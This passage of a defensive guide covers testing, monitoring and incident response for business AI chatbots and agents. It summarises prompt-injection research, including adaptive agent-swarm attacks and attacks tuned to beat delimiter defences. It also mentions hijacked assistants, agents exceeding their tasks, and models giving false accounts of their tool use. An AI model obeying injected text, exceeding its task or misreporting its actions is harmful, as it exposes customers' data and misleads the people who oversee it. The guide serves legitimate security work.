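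A related NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, will probably be more useful for choosing controls. It describes planned controls for language-model assistants, agents and tuned predictive models, which match the insurer's systems well. So far, NIST has published an annotated outline for predictive models, but not the finished controls. A private insurer can use these drafts as checklists, but it shouldn't sign a contract that requires it to comply with them, because the text may change.

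### What a small firm can leave out

A firm with one rented chatbot can complete a useful version of the threat model in an afternoon. The owner, the person who looks after the website and the person who answers customers can do most of the work. They need a lawyer only for promises that could cost a lot of money.

Jason Rebholz, who runs Evoke Security, gives Pivot Point Security a quick way to start, which is to look for two dangerous combinations. In the first, a system reads untrusted content, can access sensitive data and has a way to send that data out. In the second, it reads untrusted content and can use privileged tools.

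The insurer's assistant meets the first description if it can load outside web addresses, and its chatbot meets the second because it can change contact details. The claims model meets neither, so this check would miss extraction and weight theft. It would also miss false promises, because a chatbot can make them without access to any sensitive data or tools. A small firm should therefore add the question "What could it tell a customer that would cost us or them money?"

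If the firm hasn't tuned a model, it can leave out the training diagram and the theft of model weights. It can also skip MAESTRO, the calculations of expected loss and the separate company-wide register. Sorting threats into "fix now", "fix later" and "accept" is enough when there are only six or seven.

A small firm still needs the list of AI tools, the "never do" rules, a spending limit and a named person who can switch off the chatbot. It can easily overlook unapproved tools because nobody has the job of looking for them. An employee who pastes customer records into a free chatbot may expose more data than the firm's own chatbot can reach.

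## Testing, monitoring and responding

The last of the four questions is whether the team did a good enough job. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, the team needs to know how often the system fails and how much testing supports that figure.

### Turning a row into a test

Each row of a threat model can become a test with a goal, a number of attempts and a pass rule. The goal has to be a checkable outcome, such as changing another customer's email address. "Try to break the chatbot" is too vague, because two testers could disagree about whether they had succeeded. The team should write the pass rule before testing, when it can't be tempted to adjust the rule to excuse failures it has already seen.

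The number of test attempts needed depends on the control. Code that compares a customer number with a login gives the same result every time, so testers can bypass the model and send each kind of invalid request once. Tests of the model's behaviour need to be repeated because it can respond differently to the same input.

| Threat | Goal of the test | Attempts | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover through a tool | Change another customer's details | Each kind of invalid request, sent straight to the tool | No change |
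| Wrong statement about insurance cover | Get an opinion on whether a policy covers a loss | 300 different questions based on real ones | No opinions |
| Assistant hijacked by an email | Put another customer's details in a draft | 20 hours by a skilled tester who revises each attempt | No such draft without a warning |
| Extraction | Exceed the monthly query limit using several logins | Once per release | The system refuses and staff receive an alert |

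### The rule of three

Suppose the chatbot passes all 300 questions about cover. It could still fail in one of every 100 conversations, because a chatbot with that failure rate has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 independent tests. In general, a chatbot with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n independent tests. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the rule of three, which says that if n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

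| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 200,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%.

Testing before release can't confirm very low error rates. If a company accepts five wrong promises in 200,000 conversations, it would need about 120,000 tests without a wrong promise to show that its chatbot meets that standard. It would do better to have software compare every fee and deadline in the chatbot's live answers with the database.

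The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Asking one question 300 times mostly shows how the chatbot handles that question. If one employee writes all 300 questions, they may leave out the misspellings, anger and half-explained problems in real customers' messages.

### Why an attacker breaks the bound

An attacker looks for the input most likely to make the chatbot fail. Suppose an odd phrase always gets past the chatbot's safeguards, but no ordinary customer would type it. The 300 clean tests still give a valid bound on the failure rate for ordinary customers, but an attacker who finds the phrase succeeds every time and can share it with others.

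*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test in which no attack succeeds can be misleading. The Google DeepMind researchers built an attacker from 16 AI agents that shared notes while revising their prompt injections. When three weaker Gemini models powered the agents, Gemini 4 Argon resisted them in all 100 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts in each. The rule of three would suggest that fewer than 3% of those scenarios were vulnerable. But when Gemini 4 Argon itself powered the agents, the attack succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full 320.

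The researchers had switched off the safeguards outside the model, and the attacker was trying to trigger tool calls that weren't necessarily harmful. The figures therefore measure the model's own resistance, not the danger to a finished product. In a smaller test with the outside safeguards on, a weaker attacker still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against an older Gemini model.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested the independence assumption more directly at OpenAI. Two automated attackers had the same number of queries. One made independent attempts, while the other learned from each reply and succeeded more often, especially with more queries.

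Large red-teaming programmes, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, suggest that persistence helps human attackers too. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025, successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. On a curated set of attacks from an earlier competition, success rates approached 100% within ten queries for most models, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*.

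Dziemian and colleagues also found that winning attacks sometimes failed when rerun on the same model. A team that has fixed a flaw should therefore repeat the original attack several times. If the attack still works half the time, a single retest will miss the flaw half the time, but five retests will all miss it only about 3% of the time.

Published attack collections can also give false confidence. The 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues released publicly had worked on an open-weight Qwen model but on none of the closed models tested, so a company learns very little if it tries them on a closed model and sees no failures.

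Skilled testing is affordable for one or two dangerous features. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes an exercise in which seven experts spent 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000, and submitted 2,894 attack strategies, 386 of which worked against at least one model. At the same hourly rate, 20 hours would cost about $2,800. The team should report the effort along with the result, for example "no success in 20 hours by a tester who could see the tool calls", because "0% attack success" would suggest a certainty that the test can't provide.

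### From 80% to 15% in the STRIDE-AI case study

In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (May 2026) report that their adaptation of STRIDE helped cut the attack success rate on a chatbot from 80% to 15%. They call the chatbot "deployed", but they tested it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no real user data. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open-weight model, answered questions about a fictional company's products and took customers' emails as input.

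The researchers ran 50 attack prompts, ten in each of five categories, three times each, for 150 interactions. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot strayed from its task, disclosed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. They then stripped markup from retrieved documents, put tags around customers' emails and tested again. The success rate fell in every category, to between 10% and 20%.

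Attacks still succeeded in 15% of the interactions, or about 22 of 150, which leaves little protection against an attacker who can try again. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.85^10, or 80%, the same as the success rate for a single attempt before the changes. Alternatively, seven or eight of the 50 prompts might work every time and the rest never, in which case an attacker with one of the working prompts would need only one attempt.

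Three runs of one prompt aren't three independent tests, so the sample is closer to 50 than to 150, and even for similar prompts the 15% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The study also doesn't report any attacks adapted to the new tags. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences, including one that marks text with delimiters, and exceeded 90% success against most of them.

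The case study is reasonable evidence that two easy changes can stop many unsophisticated attacks on a weak model. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that using a single sandbox is a major limitation. They also lowered their likelihood score from 4 to 2 out of 5, which moved the risk from critical to medium. A team shouldn't make the same reduction for a chatbot that strangers can email as often as they like.

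### What to log

Some attacks will get past the tests, so the company needs records that help it notice and reconstruct them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends logging the time, the user or program, the prompt, the answer, the model version, the token count, the retrieved documents and the tool calls. An identifier should link all the steps in a session. The framework also recommends keeping every version of the system prompt. A model may answer the same prompt differently next time, so investigators need the original answer to find out what a customer saw.

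The log should record each retrieved document's version as well as its name, since somebody may have edited the file. The tool itself should record what it did, because a hijacked model's account may be false. Microsoft also wants a signal when untrusted data influences an output. A simple approximation is to flag any tool call the model makes while its input contains outside text.

| Threat | Signal in the logs | Possible innocent cause |
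|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Linked accounts cover the range of inputs unusually evenly | A client is testing the service |
| Weight theft | An account reads model files it has never used before | A new backup job |
| Prompt injection | A tool call has nothing to do with the user's request | The user changed the subject |
| Hijack through software or settings | Code in a transcript, a token used from a new address, an unapproved system prompt | A supplier moved its servers |
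| Planted document | A new text appears in answers to many unrelated questions | A new policy that affects everyone |
| False answer | A fee in the answer doesn't match the database | A temporary discount |
| Poisoned training data | A new model version treats one small group of cases differently | The old version was wrong |
| Stolen computing time | Token use rises at night | A scheduled report |
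| Agent exceeding its task | The agent repeatedly tries actions that the code refuses | A supplier changed its web address |

Alerts can overwhelm the people who read them. Suppose 20 of 200,000 monthly conversations are attacks, and a detector catches all 20 but also flags 1% of the innocent ones. Staff would receive about 2,020 alerts a month, about 1% of which would be real attacks. The company could limit urgent alerts to flagged conversations that led to a tool call, and review a sample of the other flagged conversations.

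### The privacy cost of the logs

Full prompt logs contain whatever people typed, which may include medical details, passwords and complaints about a manager. An intruder who steals the logs gets all of it, so the threat model should list the logs as an asset. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends privacy controls on prompt logs but leaves much of their design to the company.

Shorter retention reduces the harm from a leak but can also destroy evidence. One compromise is to keep the full text for 30 days, with card numbers and passwords masked, and a smaller record of account identifiers, token counts, tool calls and document versions for a year. The smaller record is usually enough to recognise a slow extraction campaign, which shows up mainly in how accounts behave. It is less useful if someone discovers after six months that a planted document has been misleading customers, because the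 company could find out which sessions used the document but not what the chatbot told customers.

Staff should have to give a reason before opening a logged conversation, and the system should record that they did. When an incident begins, the company should suspend automatic deletion for the affected sessions. It should also tell employees that it logs their use of an internal assistant, and it should not use the logs to judge their performance. Otherwise, they may go back to unapproved tools.

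### Switching off one tool

A company that can only switch off the whole chatbot will hesitate to do so, because thousands of customers may be using it. Each tool the chatbot can use should therefore have its own off switch in the application's code, which the application checks before every call to that tool. Instructing the model not to use a tool isn't enough, since an attacker may persuade the model to ignore the instruction. If the application itself is compromised, the company can still stop the tool by revoking its access key.

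The chatbot also needs a replacement answer, such as a phone number for changing an address, or it may promise a change it can no longer make. The company can build similar switches to turn off a document source or memory.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containment, but an attacker could keep stealing while staff make them. Staff can switch off a tool immediately because that destroys no evidence. Before clearing a memory or deleting a planted document, they should block its use and copy it, because removing it destroys evidence.

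### Plans for three events

Microsoft advises designing responses in advance so that nobody has to improvise under pressure. One page for each likely event is enough to start with.

| | Suspected extraction | Hijacked chatbot | False public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Limit queries across the linked accounts | Switch off the tool the attacker used | Stop the chatbot answering on that subject |
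| Evidence to save | Queries, answers, payment and login records | Conversation, retrieved texts, tool calls, prompt and model versions | Exact question and answer, date, cited page |
| People to tell | Account holder, lawyer, model supplier if there is one | Affected customers, supplier, authorities where the law requires it | Everyone who received the statement, the policy's owner, the press office |
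| Correction | Tighten limits and output detail | Reverse the changes, remove planted text, replace keys | Correct the source and publish the right information |

**Suspected extraction** rarely justifies an instant ban, because the alert may be false. Staff should call the account holder and work out how much of the model could be revealed by the answers it has already given, which the company can't take back. If whoever is copying the model may be a fraudster looking for gaps in a filter, the company should also review recent cases that only just passed the filter.

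After a hijack, staff should search the logs for other sessions that used the same text or technique. If the attacker changed customers' contact details, the company has to warn them at their old addresses, because a warning sent to the new ones would go to the attacker. Before the company switches the tool back on, testers should try the original attack and variations of it.

**A false public statement** needs a correction that states the right information plainly and tells people what to do if they relied on the wrong version. Staff should also find out where the statement came from and, if somebody planted it, follow the hijack plan too. If the statement could affect a listed company's share price, a lawyer has to decide quickly whether the company must make a formal announcement.

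The plans should list the legal deadlines for reporting incidents. Under EU data protection law, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that all 50 US states have breach notification laws. The Cloud Security Alliance points to possible duties in Europe under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive and, for financial companies, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Article 73 of the EU AI Act adds a duty to report serious incidents, but only for providers of high-risk systems. An extraction campaign or a false refund promise may not trigger any of these duties.

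### What the current guidance covers

Official guidance only partly covers these three events. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers. Their definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an attacker, so it covers an agent that exceeds its task but not a hijacked chatbot. Even so, the practice of verifying and strengthening containment before letting the agent resume is useful in both cases.

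Eddy (2026) reported on 3 December, in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, that CISA's latest guidance is about containing intrusions by attackers who use AI agents. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is broader because it covers harm from an AI system's mistaken judgments as well as from cyberattacks.

Industry groups offer more practical help. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff who know little about generative AI. The Coalition for Secure AI's six sample playbooks cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, planted memories and documents, and stolen cloud credentials. None covers extraction or a false public statement, so a company has to write those plans itself. The coalition also recommends discussing a practice scenario every quarter, and those sessions are a good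 time to check that the switches work and the phone numbers are current.

### When to reopen the threat model

Some changes should reopen the relevant rows without waiting for the next scheduled review.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or wider rights for an old one | The worst action an attacker could cause, and every "never do" rule |
| A new data source or memory | Who can add text, and what happens if it is false |
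| A new model version | All the repeated tests |
| A rewritten system prompt | Tests of the rules it supports |
| New users, languages or countries | Realistic questions from those users, and local law |
| A new screen or program that uses the output | Whether it could run the output as code or act on it |
| A decision to tune the model | Weight theft, poisoning and leaked training data |
| An incident at the company or a supplier | The control that failed, or the threat nobody listed |

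Moving the same model into a new product also counts as a change. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had contrasting results in coding and on a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that, even with safeguards on, attacks on the graphical interface succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time. If a supplier can update a hosted model without warning, the company should ask for a fixed version or run a short set of tests daily to detect changes.

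The Coalition for Secure AI recommends reviewing each incident within one to two weeks of resolving it and updating the threat model with the findings. A company that edits its system prompt every week can't pay for 20 hours of skilled testing each time. It can run the 300 automated questions before each release and bring in the skilled tester when the chatbot gains a tool, a data source or a new model.
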